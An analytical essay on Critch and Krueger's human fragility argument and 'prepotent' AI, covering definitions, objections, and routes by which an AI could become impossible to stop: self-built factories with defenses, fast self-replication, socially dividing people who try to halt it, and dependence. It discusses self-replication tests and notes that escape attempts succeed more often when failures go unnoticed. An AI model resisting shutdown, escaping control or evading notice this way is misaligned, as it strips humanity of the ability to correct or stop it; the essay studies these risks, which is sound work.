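# Prepotent AI and the human fragility argument

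## The argument and its origin

An AI system is "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, in a way no group of humans could stop or reverse. According to the human fragility argument, such a system would probably make the Earth unlivable for people if somebody deployed it without first working to make it safe. This is because people can live only within a narrow range of physical conditions, and most of the possible states of the Earth are outside that range. Critch and Krueger (2020) set out the argument under this name, and use "prepotent" in this sense, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*.

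Andrew Critch was then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley and David Krueger at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Most of their report surveys twenty-nine directions for technical research, such as methods for shutting a system down safely or for letting several parties share control of one, with notes on how the work could backfire. The argument takes up a few pages near the front and helps to motivate the rest.

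They wrote for AI researchers who already had some interest in preventing human extinction and wanted to know what technical work on it might look like. Critch thought earlier research agendas had avoided addressing the subject directly. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he suggested reading the 2016 agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* while pretending that existential risk is ridiculous. He said it still reads well that way, as a paper about tipping over vases. He wanted a document that keeps its focus on extinction throughout.

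Critch and Krueger did not want to argue about how likely extinction is. In their preface, they say they are not trying to show that AI will probably cause it. Critch explained in the interview that a reader who puts the chance at 1% and a reader who puts it at 30% both have reason to think about the problem, and he saw no point in dividing them. The report cites a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which machine learning researchers gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from machines that outperform people at every task. But Critch and Krueger use the survey mainly to show how much researchers disagree.

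The disclaimer is compatible with the word "likely" in the argument's conclusion because that conclusion is conditional. It describes what would follow if someone deployed a prepotent system with no safety work behind it, and leaves open whether anyone will ever build one. A person could therefore accept the whole argument and still think extinction from AI very improbable.

### Why extinction, and what the basic terms mean

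Critch and Krueger chose to write about extinction, rather than global catastrophe in general, because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. Critch said that computer scientists have little patience for vague concepts, so he picked the question that is easiest to settle, which is whether humans exist. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to introduce the term "existential risk", uses it more broadly to include futures that permanently cut short humanity's potential. Critch prefers "societal-scale risk" for the wider class.

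On this measure, an AI system that kept humanity alive in misery for ever would count as a success. Critch and Krueger don't claim otherwise, but they defend the choice on practical grounds, arguing that many of the methods that help against extinction should help against other catastrophes too.

They also think that if humanity goes extinct within a century, people will almost certainly have caused it. No natural event has wiped out humanity in the past 10,000 years. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of a first event after n uneventful trials at 1/(n + 2), so after 100 centuries without extinction, it gives a chance of about 1% for the next century. They call this application of the rule naive, and it is, because an extinct species could not do the count, but it is enough for their purpose of directing attention to human activities.

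"Existential safety" is their term for the preservation of the human species from extinction. They needed it because people worried about extinction had been saying "AI safety" when they meant something much more specific. Critch had often heard that self-driving car navigation "is not really AI safety", which is confusing because preventing crashes is a safety problem. He sees the two problems as similar. A car's controller has to keep the car in states where it is on the road and not overheating, and humanity has to stay within the states of the world where humans exist. The fragility argument also treats safety as staying within a region of states, and adds a claim about how small that region is.

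AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to behave in accordance with the values of someone else, whether one person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Success is hard to define for humanity as a whole because people want incompatible things. Critch and Krueger avoid this difficulty by using survival as the criterion. They call a prepotent system misaligned if its deployment would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot survive, and they also call such a system unsurvivable AI. Critch later told the Future of Life Institute that he thought "unsurvivable" was the better word and had gone along with "misaligned" because some test readers liked it. "Unsurvivable" does fit the fragility argument better, because "misaligned" suggests a judgment about values and the argument depends only on whether people can survive.

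A prepotent deployment event happens when someone puts a prepotent system to use or when a system already in use becomes prepotent. Critch and Krueger imagine one group running a powerful system that manages machine learning projects online but lacks some key ability. A second group publishes an algorithm as open source, and the first group's system picks it up, gains the missing ability and becomes prepotent, though nobody decided to deploy a prepotent system. Because nobody worked to make the combination safe, Critch and Krueger apply the human fragility argument to this case and judge the result relatively likely to be unsurvivable.

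### The argument in four claims

The compact form of the argument opens with the sentence "Most potential future states of the Earth are unsurvivable to humanity." Critch and Krueger infer from this that deploying a prepotent system with no effort to make it safe is likely to bring about one of those states. They add that more and better coordinated safety effort would lower the risk. Finally, they acknowledge that without a rigorous theory of global human safety, it is hard to tell how dangerous any particular system is or how much further effort would reduce the danger.

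The opening claim rests on humans having more specific needs than machines, which engineers can already build to run under the sea or on Mars. Critch's example is that increasing the amount of almost any chemical element on Earth would kill humans. He compares the futures humans could survive to a keyhole through which somebody would have to steer the system.

Critch and Krueger consider the obvious objection that humans have maintained the conditions they need for as long as they have existed, so doing so can't be all that hard. They reply that an arbitrarily generated prepotent system would most likely be deadly, just as an arbitrarily generated planet would be. The comparison is brief but has some merit. The historical record shows how people fare when changes come from nature or from other people, and mostly when they have time to adapt or correct course. It is weak evidence about an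 unstoppable change on the scale of all human history.

Written out as premises, with the two that Critch and Krueger leave unstated marked as such, the argument looks like this:

1. In most possible future states of the Earth, humans cannot survive.
2. A prepotent AI system, once deployed, changes the Earth on a global scale, and no group of humans can stop or reverse the change.
3. (Unstated) If the change is heading for a deadly state, nobody can halt it before it kills.
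4. (Unstated) Where nobody has worked on safety, the share of deadly states among the possible ones is a guide to the probability that the system brings one about.
5. Therefore, deploying a prepotent system without safety effort will probably make the Earth unsurvivable.
6. More safety effort, and better coordinated effort, lowers that probability.
7. There is no rigorous theory of global human safety, so nobody can say with confidence how large the risk from a given system is or how far more effort would reduce it.

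The definition of prepotence does not quite establish premise 3. Critch and Krueger call a transformation unstoppable even when humans can still alter its character, and they allow that people "might still have some ability to channel or direct the impact" after deployment. For example, people might be unable to stop a machine-run industry from spreading across the continents but still able to keep it from polluting the air. Critch and Krueger also expect that the changes might not doom anyone at first and would kill by compounding over time, which would give people time to act. The conclusion follows only if nothing people did in that time would save them.

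The argument depends most on premise 4, which is also the easiest step to dispute, because a count of states gives a probability only when combined with a rule for weighting them. People build AI systems for their own purposes, so whether the results resemble random draws from the space of possible Earths needs separate discussion.

ARCHES also gives a supporting argument that the compact version omits. Human survival depends on many conditions at once, and the failure of any one of them is enough to end it. Each route to extinction may therefore be improbable while the chance that at least one occurs is much higher. To use invented numbers, if each of ten conditions had an independent 5% chance of a fatal breach, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The breaches may well not be independent, since a process that protects the oxygen might protect the water for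 the same reason. Still, this argument does not require a survey of possible Earths. Someone who rejects premise 4 could use it instead, but would have to estimate the individual risks.

To keep the later premises distinct, let r(e) be the probability that a prepotent system is unsurvivable when people have put an amount e of coordinated safety effort into it. Critch and Krueger hold that r(0) is high, that r falls as e grows, and that nobody knows the shape of the curve. They describe this as a question about the distribution from which the system comes, which depends on how much effort humanity makes.

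Is it consistent to call r(0) high while admitting that nobody can measure the risk from any particular system? I̶t̶ ̶i̶s̶.̶ 

This is probably true, since the high value of r applies to an arbitrary system that nobody tried to make safe, and a general tendency can be clear even when individual cases are not. But few developers deploy a system with no safety effort at all, so the practical question for any real project is how quickly r falls as that effort increases. Critch and Krueger don't estimate this.

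### Forerunners

The fear that machines might escape human control dates back at least to the nineteenth century, when the English novelist Samuel Butler voiced it. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible and considered the consequences. He expected them to surpass human abilities before long, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Critch and Krueger quote this passage, which anticipates the idea of an unstoppable system but does not mention the physical conditions people need.

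Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, came closer to explaining how people could lose control of machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) began with existing checkers programs, which could learn to beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He argued that such machines could be dangerous without being more intelligent than people, because they are faster, and people's criticism of what they do may come long after it could have mattered. In his view, averting a disaster requires both an action that would change the machine's course and someone who knows in time that the action is needed. He compared the lack of this knowledge to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because he receives no signals about where his limbs are.

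Wiener's examples range from a bottle factory that bankrupts its owner by making unsalable stock to a machine trained on war games that wins on points and sacrifices the nation's survival. He wrote that if we cannot interfere efficiently with a machine once it is running, we had better be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we really desire. Critch and Krueger introduce this passage as a warning about machines with which we "cannot interfere". Their omission of "efficiently" matters because Wiener's factory owner could have stopped the line at any moment had he known he should, whereas a prepotent system would keep going even if every human agreed to stop it. Wiener's danger also comes from a badly chosen purpose, while the fragility argument starts from how few states of the Earth are safe for humans.

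Critch and Krueger credit four more recent authors for the conclusion that a prepotent system could easily prove unsurvivable, but they don't explain which step each supplied. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, warned that the greatest danger lies in people's mistaken belief that they understand AI, which bears most directly on the admission in premise 7. Carl Shulman's 2010 manuscript on "basic AI drives" took up Stephen Omohundro's proposal that systems with very different goals would share some intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources, and considered what catastrophes might result. Murray Shanahan's 2015 book *The Technological Singularity* explained to general readers how machines might reach and pass human-level intelligence, and the dangers if they did. Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2018) extended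 the worry to technology in general, suggesting that some future invention might devastate civilization by default unless the world changes how it governs itself.

Critch and Krueger's emphasis differs from that of Shulman's manuscript. They try to avoid assuming that a dangerous system is a rational agent with goals. The fragility argument suits that aim because it can apply to a group of interacting programs that have no goals.

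The human fragility argument is easily confused with the later, unrelated Argument from Human Frailty, which Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The Future of Life Institute interview adds to the confusion by using "human frailty" for the idea in ARCHES. The "frailties" in Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction are failings such as recklessness, bias and poor foresight in the people who build, use and regulate AI. On this argument, AI endangers humanity only in combination with such failings, and because there is good reason to curb them anyway, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of machine takeover. Swoboda and colleagues find that last step unconvincing, partly because working out which failings matter most may itself require studying those scenarios. Critch and Krueger's fragility concerns what human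 bodies can withstand, and they offer it as a reason to take prepotent AI more seriously.

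## What counts as prepotent AI, and how it differs from transformative AI

Critch and Krueger define prepotence by two conditions, the size of the change to humanity's habitat and people's inability to stop or reverse it. They say this habitat is "currently the Earth", which allows for people living elsewhere one day. The definition concerns what would happen on deployment, so an unused system in a laboratory is already prepotent if releasing it would have these effects.

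In English, "prepotent" usually means very powerful or predominant. Related words in several Romance languages can also mean arrogant or despotic, but Critch and Krueger don't intend that sense. A prepotent system needn't be domineering or have any attitude toward people.

### How large the change has to be

The report's definition of prepotent AI compares a system's impact with everything humanity has done to the planet so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, an online digest of the report, also uses "the entire effect of humanity so far" as the comparison. That effect includes all the farmland, cities, dams and mines, the cleared forests, the extinct species and the altered atmosphere. In his Future of Life Institute interview, Critch set a lower threshold, describing a system that transforms the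 world as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. An unstoppable AI system that caused one more industrial revolution would be prepotent by his spoken definition but perhaps not by the report's.

Critch and Krueger give no unit for measuring transformations, so borderline cases seem hard to settle. This matters less for the fragility argument, because a transformation much smaller than all the changes humans have made throughout history could still kill everyone, so their threshold seems, if anything, too high for their purpose.

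### What "unstoppable" means

By their definition, a change is unstoppable if no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse it, even if every member suddenly agreed to try. The largest such group is all of humanity, so the test is whether people could stop or reverse the change if everyone on Earth agreed to try.

If a general conquered the world with an army of machines that halt whenever he orders it, the army would not be prepotent, even though everyone else would be helpless against it. If all humans agreed to stop the army, the general would be among them and could order it to halt. The concept therefore excludes the domination of some people by others, however permanent it looks. That is reasonable in a report about extinction, but a report about tyranny would need to cover such cases.

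Stopping a change is also different from altering its character. Critch imagined an unstoppable system that spreads across the world building infrastructure for people's health and education. A town might persuade it to build a clinic instead of a school, and countries might get it to change its plans, but it would keep building. If this influence counted as stopping, hardly anything would be unstoppable, since people can nearly always affect the details.

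Another, better reason for the rule is that people who can halt a process can stop it before they understand a mistake, look at what went wrong and start again. If they can only steer the process, they have to know which direction is safe for as long as it runs.

People can steer a prepotent system only to a limited extent. If they could make it dismantle its own work, they could reverse the change it had caused, and it would not be prepotent. A system that reliably obeyed every instruction from even one person could not be prepotent either, because that person could tell it to stop.

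### Why the definition leaves out intelligence and intent

Critch and Krueger use "AI system" to mean any collection of one or more automated decision-making units. The units may cooperate or compete, and they may have different makers. A thousand trading programs that have no information about each other can therefore make up one system, and that system can be prepotent even if none of the programs has an ambitious goal.

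Critch also distinguishes a system from a technology. He compares a single system to a strawberry on toast, and a technology to strawberry jam spread all over the toast. A developer may correctly conclude that one copy of a program poses no threat to civilization. But if others then copy it, modify it and install it everywhere, the resulting technology can be unstoppable even though no single copy is.

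Defining prepotence by a system's effects keeps the concept useful whatever form AI takes, but nobody can establish prepotence by inspecting the software alone. Critch and Krueger define it "relative to humanity", and people's strength can change while the system stays the same. They describe a war that destroys the resources or coordination people would have needed to control or survive a technology already in use, making the technology unsurvivable even though it hasn't changed. Similarly, an AI system could become prepotent because people became less able to stop it.

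Developers might therefore deploy a prepotent system without realizing it. Critch and Krueger treat this as a separate risk. They think avoiding it would take a rigorous theory for recognizing when a system is, or might become, prepotent, and that the theory would have to account for systems whose behavior hides their capabilities. The definition specifies what developers would be trying to detect, but it doesn't provide that theory.

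### The comparison with transformative AI

The closest existing concept is transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was explaining a charitable funder's priorities and wanted a term for the most important developments, regardless of whether machines would think like people.

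Because the rough version leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed one. Under it, AI is transformative if it meets at least one of these descriptions:

- It could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or over half of total world wages, at about the cost of employing people.
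- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. For example, a system that could do most jobs would meet the detailed definition but change very little if nobody chose to use it.

The funder, Open Philanthropy, later published a note to clarify the "extremely large magnitude" it meant, since people also call technologies transformative when they mean something much smaller. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, kept the larger meaning in 2025, tying the term to "societal change comparable to the industrial revolution". However, usage still varies. *Beyond the AI Hype*, a policy report from the Centre for Future Generations, uses the term for any "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power".

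Critch and Krueger present prepotent AI as the subset of transformative AI, as Karnofsky defines it, that people cannot stop. They say that transformative AI roughly corresponds to the impact condition in their own definition. The match is only rough because Karnofsky's definition requires change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, while theirs requires change on the scale of all of human history. Every prepotent system is therefore transformative, but a transformative system that people cannot stop is not prepotent if its impact is too small.

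Karnofsky called the two historical revolutions "permanent" changes, but a change can be permanent simply because people want to keep it. Most people who have running water and antibiotics, for example, have no wish to go back. Transformative AI therefore need not be unstoppable. Prepotence concerns whether people could reverse the change if they wanted to.

Another definition of transformative AI makes it harder to distinguish from prepotent AI. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) describes three levels of transformative AI. AI is narrowly transformative if it changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare; transformative if it changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did; and radically transformative if its effects are on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, which is the level Karnofsky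 had in mind. At every level, the change must be "practically irreversible", meaning that no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it.

That sounds very like prepotence, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone count a change as irreversible when reversing it would require extreme sacrifices, while Critch and Krueger require that people be unable to reverse it. Electricity illustrates the difference. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say that trying to eliminate it now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life by disrupting things such as healthcare and international trade. Critch said in the interview that if all humans decided never to use electricity again, the transition would be very difficult but "we probably could do it".

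These statements are compatible. Humanity could give up electricity, though enormous numbers of people might die as a result, so electricity is practically irreversible but not unstoppable in Critch's sense. But he adds that people's dependence on a technology is a major way in which AI could become prepotent, and it isn't obvious how to fit this with a definition that doesn't mention the harm from stopping. If everyone depends on a technology and would die without it, it seems more sensible to say that they can't stop it, even though they are physically able to switch it off. "Ability" would then mean the ability to stop the change and live.

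### Some cases

Critch's example of AI that is transformative without being prepotent is a robot that sells solar panels door to door. It sells them so cheaply that every roof soon has them. People no longer need fossil fuels, and geopolitics changes because states depend less on one another for energy. The robot is not prepotent because people could end its sales by all agreeing not to answer the door.

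The internet is slightly harder to classify. Critch said that one might call it transformative, and he and Krueger mention it as a machine that has no owner and is not easy to shut down by legitimate means. But people run the cables, exchanges and data centers, and if all of humanity wanted the internet gone, they could unplug it. Surveillance that keeps a government in power forever is stoppable for the same reason, as long as officials can still turn it off. *Beyond the AI Hype* gives surveillance that irreversibly changes power structures as one example of a transformative technology, so such surveillance can be transformative without being prepotent.

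Critch and Krueger also consider a machine economy, a network of automated firms that can sustain and expand itself without human workers or customers. They say it could be prepotent, because people would have nothing left to offer the firms in trade and so no leverage over what they do. But people without that leverage might still be able to stop the firms by force, for example by cutting the power lines. A machine economy is prepotent only if it could also withstand a determined attempt by everyone to shut it down.

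### Superintelligence

Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence in 1998 as an intellect far beyond the best human minds in almost every area, from science to social skills. Critch and Krueger avoid building on this idea because a system could threaten human survival with only some of those abilities. Bostrom also argued in 2014 that a superintelligence would probably be unstoppable, but they think his argument relies on an assumption of rational agency, which they try to avoid.

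Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he didn't want people to put off the problem until superintelligence arrives. He wanted to start from the least capable systems that could pose an existential threat, and he described prepotence as a broader category than superintelligence.

Prepotent AI is a broader category than superintelligence only if Bostrom is right that every superintelligence would be unstoppable. Otherwise the two categories merely overlap. A system that outdid people at every kind of thinking, but gave advice when asked and shut down when told to, would be superintelligent but not prepotent. A system might also be prepotent without being superintelligent if it overwhelmed people through one or two abilities, such as copying itself very quickly, and was incompetent at everything else. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a 2020 commentary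 on the interview, supports the distinction because it helps people make progress on the risks. The distinction at least lets people argue about control without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

### Unsurvivable AI and the order of events

Critch and Krueger draw three nested sets. Transformative AI is the largest, prepotent AI lies inside it, and unsurvivable AI lies inside that. Each set has its own deployment event, and since a member of a smaller set also belongs to the larger ones, the events can only come in one order:

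T(transformative) ≤ T(prepotent) ≤ T(unsurvivable)

The three times may be the same if the first transformative system anyone deploys is unsurvivable from the beginning. They may also be years apart, and the later events may never happen.

The solar-panel example can be extended to show what people can still do at each stage. When the robot goes on sale, it is set to change the world greatly, but people may be able to stop or reverse the change. Suppose the robot's successors then build their own factories, which eventually repair and defend themselves so well that nobody can close them. The prepotent event happens at that point, because people can no longer end the expansion, although they might still persuade the system to keep its factories away from farmland and rivers. If pollution later becomes so bad that people can do nothing to prevent their extinction, the unsurvivable event has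 happened.

People need not be dead, or even ill, when a technology becomes unsurvivable. Critch explained that it becomes unsurvivable in 2085 if people in that year are doomed, no matter when they die. The date marks when they lose their last chance to survive, which could happen without anyone noticing.

It may also be unclear which system caused unsurvivable conditions. Critch and Krueger ask in a footnote whether system A has "brought about" them if A builds system B and B does so. They leave the question open, but say that anyone making a scientific claim that a system will not bring about such conditions would have to answer it.

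Critch regretted calling these systems "misaligned" partly because the label carries a value judgment, implying that any prepotent system people can survive is aligned enough. *The Need for Better Terminology* adds the practical concern that systems could each do what their users want and still collectively drive humanity extinct. Calling that outcome "misaligned" would lead researchers to look for a faulty system when there might not be one.

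### Is every unsurvivable system prepotent?

Critch and Krueger say that any unsurvivable system is "automatically prepotent", presumably because people could survive a change they could stop or reverse. This is nearly right, but the argument needs more support for both conditions in the definition.

If an AI system released a disease that killed every human but harmed no other species, the forests, oceans and air would stay much the same. In physical terms, the system probably wouldn't have transformed the Earth as much as humanity has over its whole history, at least at first. It would meet that threshold only if the significance of a change includes its effects on people, in which case human extinction is surely significant enough. Critch and Krueger don't say that these effects count, but counting them fits their interest in the Earth as a habitat, since a place full of deadly germs is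 a very different habitat.

Dependence also creates a problem for the other condition. Suppose an automated farming system produces all the world's food and is slowly poisoning the soil beyond recovery. If people leave it running, they will eventually die of the poison, and if they switch it off, they will starve before they can grow their own food. On the literal definition, the system is unsurvivable but not prepotent, because humanity can stop it. If "ability" means the ability to stop the change and live, as the electricity case suggested, then humanity lacks that ability here and the system is no longer a counterexample.

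So the claim is true on a sympathetic reading, and the order of the deployment events depends on that reading too.

Critch and Krueger use "extinctive AI" for systems that would lead to human extinction even though people could prevent it at every point, "right to the very end". Such systems are not unsurvivable, because people never lose the chance to survive. For example, people might come to prefer artificial companions to families and have fewer children each generation until there are none, though they could decide otherwise at any time.

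Critch and Krueger place extinctive AI strictly between prepotent and unsurvivable AI, and then set it aside. They expect prepotent systems to be unsurvivable by default, so they see little use for categories in between. But some extinctive systems are not prepotent. If the people in the example could have switched off their companions at any time, the technology was always stoppable, and the fragility argument doesn't apply to it. Their suggestion that careful readers take "human extinction" to mean "involuntary human extinction" therefore narrows what the argument covers.

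### Objections to the definition

Critch gave climate change as an example of something humanity can still stop, because people would succeed if they all agreed to stop it. This test is uncomfortable because people haven't all agreed, and their failure to agree is most of the problem. An AI-run industry that enriched some people and spread the damage over everyone else could go the same way. It would count as stoppable until even unanimous agreement couldn't stop it, and the people living with it might not care much whether humanity was unable to stop it or just hadn't agreed to.

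One of Critch's own examples of prepotence seems to fit the test poorly. He describes a system so socially skilled that whenever people try to unite against it, it divides them again with threats, offers and whispered remarks. Everybody wants it to stop, but nobody can hold an alliance together for long enough. If applying the test means imagining everyone in agreement, that seems to remove the system's only defense.

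The example makes sense if wanting the same thing is different from being able to act on it together. In Critch's story, people already want the same thing, but the system takes away their ability to organize. With climate change, the obstacle is people's own conflicting interests. Failures to coordinate would then count toward prepotence only when the system causes them. Many cases would be mixed, because a profitable system gives its owners both the money and the motive to oppose regulation, and it is hard to say whether the system or its owners are responsible for the obstruction.

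The best defense of the unanimity test is that it separates problems with different remedies. If people could stop a system but disagree about whether to, an agreement would be enough, and they can keep working toward one while the system remains stoppable. If they couldn't stop it even together, no treaty or election will help. Critch and Krueger treat bad social conditions, such as races between developers, as causes that make a disastrous deployment more likely, rather than as part of the definition. A system that isn't prepotent can therefore still be dangerous, because people may fail to agree to stop it.

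Another objection is that prepotence comes in degrees. Critch and Krueger write about "near-prepotent" systems, and Critch said only that people could "probably" give up electricity. Any attempt to stop a system would have some chance of success, cause some losses and have to happen before some deadline. The definition doesn't settle whether a united humanity has the "ability" to stop a system if it has a 1% chance of succeeding, or if it would certainly succeed but lose half the population.

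It is hard to deny that prepotence is a matter of degree, but this does little to weaken the fragility argument. Plenty of useful words, such as "bankrupt", mark the far end of a scale, and the argument needs only the far end, where people can no longer correct a mistake. It also keeps most of its force just short of that point, since a system that would defeat 99 out of 100 attempts to stop it is not much safer than one that would defeat them all. Treating prepotence as a matter of degree also has an advantage over a strict yes-or-no test, because people could see a system becoming harder to stop and act before it became too hard.

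The last objection is that avoiding prepotence may be a self-defeating goal. Critch thinks nobody should ever make a prepotent system. But a permanent, worldwide ban would seem to need an enforcer that no group could overrule, and that enforcer would itself be something like a prepotent system.

This objection confuses a ban that lasts with one that nobody could lift. Human inspectors could enforce a treaty for a very long time, but it would remain stoppable because the inspectors and their governments are among the people who could agree to end it. Only an automated enforcer that continued against the wishes of all humanity would meet the unstoppability condition, and it would be prepotent only if its enforcement also transformed the Earth on the required scale. A human-enforced ban is less secure. People may foolishly repeal it, and no ban on deliberately building prepotent systems would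 cover one that emerged by accident from many harmless-looking parts. These are reasons to expect that avoiding prepotence will be difficult, but they don't show that the idea makes no sense.

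## How an AI system could become impossible to stop

Critch and Krueger think a prepotent system is probably physically possible, because they see no reason why humans, a product of evolution, should be unbeatable at controlling their surroundings. That is fair, but it shows only that something could outdo people, not how an AI system would do it. ARCHES names three abilities that might be enough: technological autonomy, fast replication and social skill. Critch also describes how society could come to depend on a technology it can't give up. He and Krueger consider an economy made up of automated firms, which nobody planned as a whole.

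### Technological autonomy

Critch and Krueger call a system technologically autonomous if it can outdo the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals at new research and engineering. Such a system could design other, prepotent systems if whatever sets its priorities directs it to. It could also become prepotent itself by expanding its research in the physical world faster than people could cope with. Critch and Krueger compare people in this situation to wild animals, which have no effective response to the expansion of human industry.

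In his Future of Life Institute interview, Critch imagined a little factory that makes more factories. It does its own science, invents materials and builds robots to mine what it needs. It also builds defenses, as human societies do against each other, and by the time people want to stop it, it has nuclear weapons aimed at them. Critch said in 2020 that this was very far away, but that it might not be very long before robots could make robots that make robots.

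This route requires physical work as well as brilliant research. Someone has to mine and refine the ore, make the parts and keep the power on. As long as people do those jobs, they can stop the system by refusing to work, which is the most obvious way the route could fail. But this isn't a complete safeguard, because a system with money and good designs could pay people to build the machines that later replace them, and the builders might not know what they were contributing to.

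The available measurements mostly cover research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tracks how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at 26% for August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it, so outsiders can't easily check the figure.

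Cunningham and colleagues, also in September 2026, found that the feedback loops through which AI speeds up its own development are not yet self-sustaining. A simple calculation (an illustration, not their model) shows why this is compatible with Anthropic's figure. Suppose each round of improvement makes possible another round k times as large. If k is 0.6, the rounds add up to 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times the first, and progress slows to a halt unless people add more chips or researchers. If k is 1 or more, progress continues without those additions. AI could lead a quarter of a company's research, or even most of it, while k stayed below 1.

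Both findings concern software research on computers that people build, power and repair. Neither tests whether AI can outdo all the world's scientists or run physical production without people. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper about AI in robots and other machines, raises the possibility that sufficiently general AI could automate all physical labor. A real test of production without people would be to leave a set of machines with raw ground and sunlight and see whether they could make more of themselves, including the chips.

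### Fast replication

A virus can kill an animal far more intelligent than itself. It breaks down the animal's cells to copy itself, and the animal dies as a side effect. The virus only has to overwhelm or evade the immune system, which is one narrow problem. Critch and Krueger use this comparison to show that an AI system could in principle defeat humanity without being more intelligent than humans, if it could copy itself and consume the Earth's resources too quickly for anyone to intervene.

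If each copy makes new copies at a rate b and people remove copies at a rate d, the number of copies N changes at the rate (b − d)N. The system spreads whenever b is larger than d, regardless of how intelligent it is. If the number of copies doubled every day and nobody removed any, one copy would become over a billion in 30 days. The system would eventually run out of some resource it needs to keep growing, but people might run out of that resource too.

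Critch described tiny machines covering the planet so fast that people suffocate from breathing in the machines or their exhaust. He tentatively considered this less plausible than technological autonomy, partly because it may depend on what nanotechnology can do. Software is much easier to copy than such machines, but it spreads only to existing computers, which people own and supply with electricity. A program on every server in the world could do terrible damage without meeting Critch and Krueger's description, which also requires it to consume physical resources.

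The virus comparison is also weaker than it looks. An animal can't redesign its immune system during an infection, while people can write new defenses and disconnect machines. And a virus that kills one animal usually doesn't wipe out the species. The comparison is still good enough for Critch and Krueger's purpose, which is only to illustrate what is possible in principle.

A system may not need to copy itself to spread, because people would copy it. Critch and Krueger expect that soon after somebody builds a powerful AI system that does what its user wants, its makers will have reasons to sell copies and rival groups to reproduce it. People would be reluctant to reverse the spread because the copies would be useful.

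The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured component skills of self-replication in controlled settings. Success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but a system would have to combine these skills to spread. If escape took eight independent steps and a system had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all eight less than 2% of the time. A hundred independent attempts would give it about an 82% chance of succeeding at least once, provided the failures didn't alert anybody. Whether a system would escape therefore depends a lot on whether people notice failed attempts, which controlled tests of separate skills can't measure. These tests also can't show whether copies would survive once people were trying to remove them, or whether the copies could produce any hardware.

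### Social skill

An AI system might not need to overpower people if it could persuade them to hand over their resources. Critch and Krueger point out that one person's highly influential speech and writing, at a time of geopolitical unrest, did much to bring about the Holocaust. In Critch's story of the system that divides people whenever they unite against it, the system first wins public office with convincing speeches. It then brokers deals between countries until so many have a stake in its plans that opposing it becomes very hard.

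To become impossible to stop through persuasion, an AI system must persuade a great many people with conflicting interests, and keep persuading them after they start comparing what it has told them. Unlike the other abilities, persuasion could leave people with all the weapons and power switches they needed to stop the system, but no way to organize their use.

The Holocaust shows that words can lead to mass murder, but it is weaker evidence that words can make someone unstoppable. Hitler depended on soldiers, police and officials to carry out his orders, and an alliance of his enemies defeated him. An AI system would have some advantages he lacked, such as the ability to hold millions of private conversations at once. But it would also face people who knew it was a machine and had reasons to distrust it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) lists reactance, people's tendency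 to push back when they feel pressured, among the social mechanisms that could change the course of AI's spread. It also lists attachment, which could work in the system's favor.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations matter because giving away money is harder than telling a researcher you've changed your mind.

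These results make it difficult to argue that machines will always be clumsy at persuasion. But Critch's scenario also requires the system to keep people from acting together for months or years, when they already want it gone and other people or AI systems are warning them about it. Giving money is a much smaller concession than giving up control of a country, so skill at obtaining money may not fully carry over to obtaining control.

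### Dependence

A technology can become hard to stop just by being useful. People adopt it because it's cheaper or better, then let the alternatives decay. Eventually stopping becomes worse than carrying on, even for those who wish they had never started. This can happen even if the system has no unusual abilities and doesn't resist anyone.

Human alternatives to AI may start to decay before AI is ready to replace them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call this "anticipatory disinvestment". If a young person expects AI to do accountancy in ten years, training for years as an accountant looks like a poor investment, and firms have less reason to pay for that training. The resulting shortage of accountants then increases the need for automation.

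Critch and Krueger worry about a broader loss of human ability, which they call enfeeblement. If machines do most of the work, people may become physically and mentally weaker and mismanage the dangerous technologies they have inherited. They suggest tracking attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and similar measures to detect a widespread decline. In 2020 they noted that much of the research on technology and health was observational, which made it hard to separate the effects of technology from other influences on people's lives.

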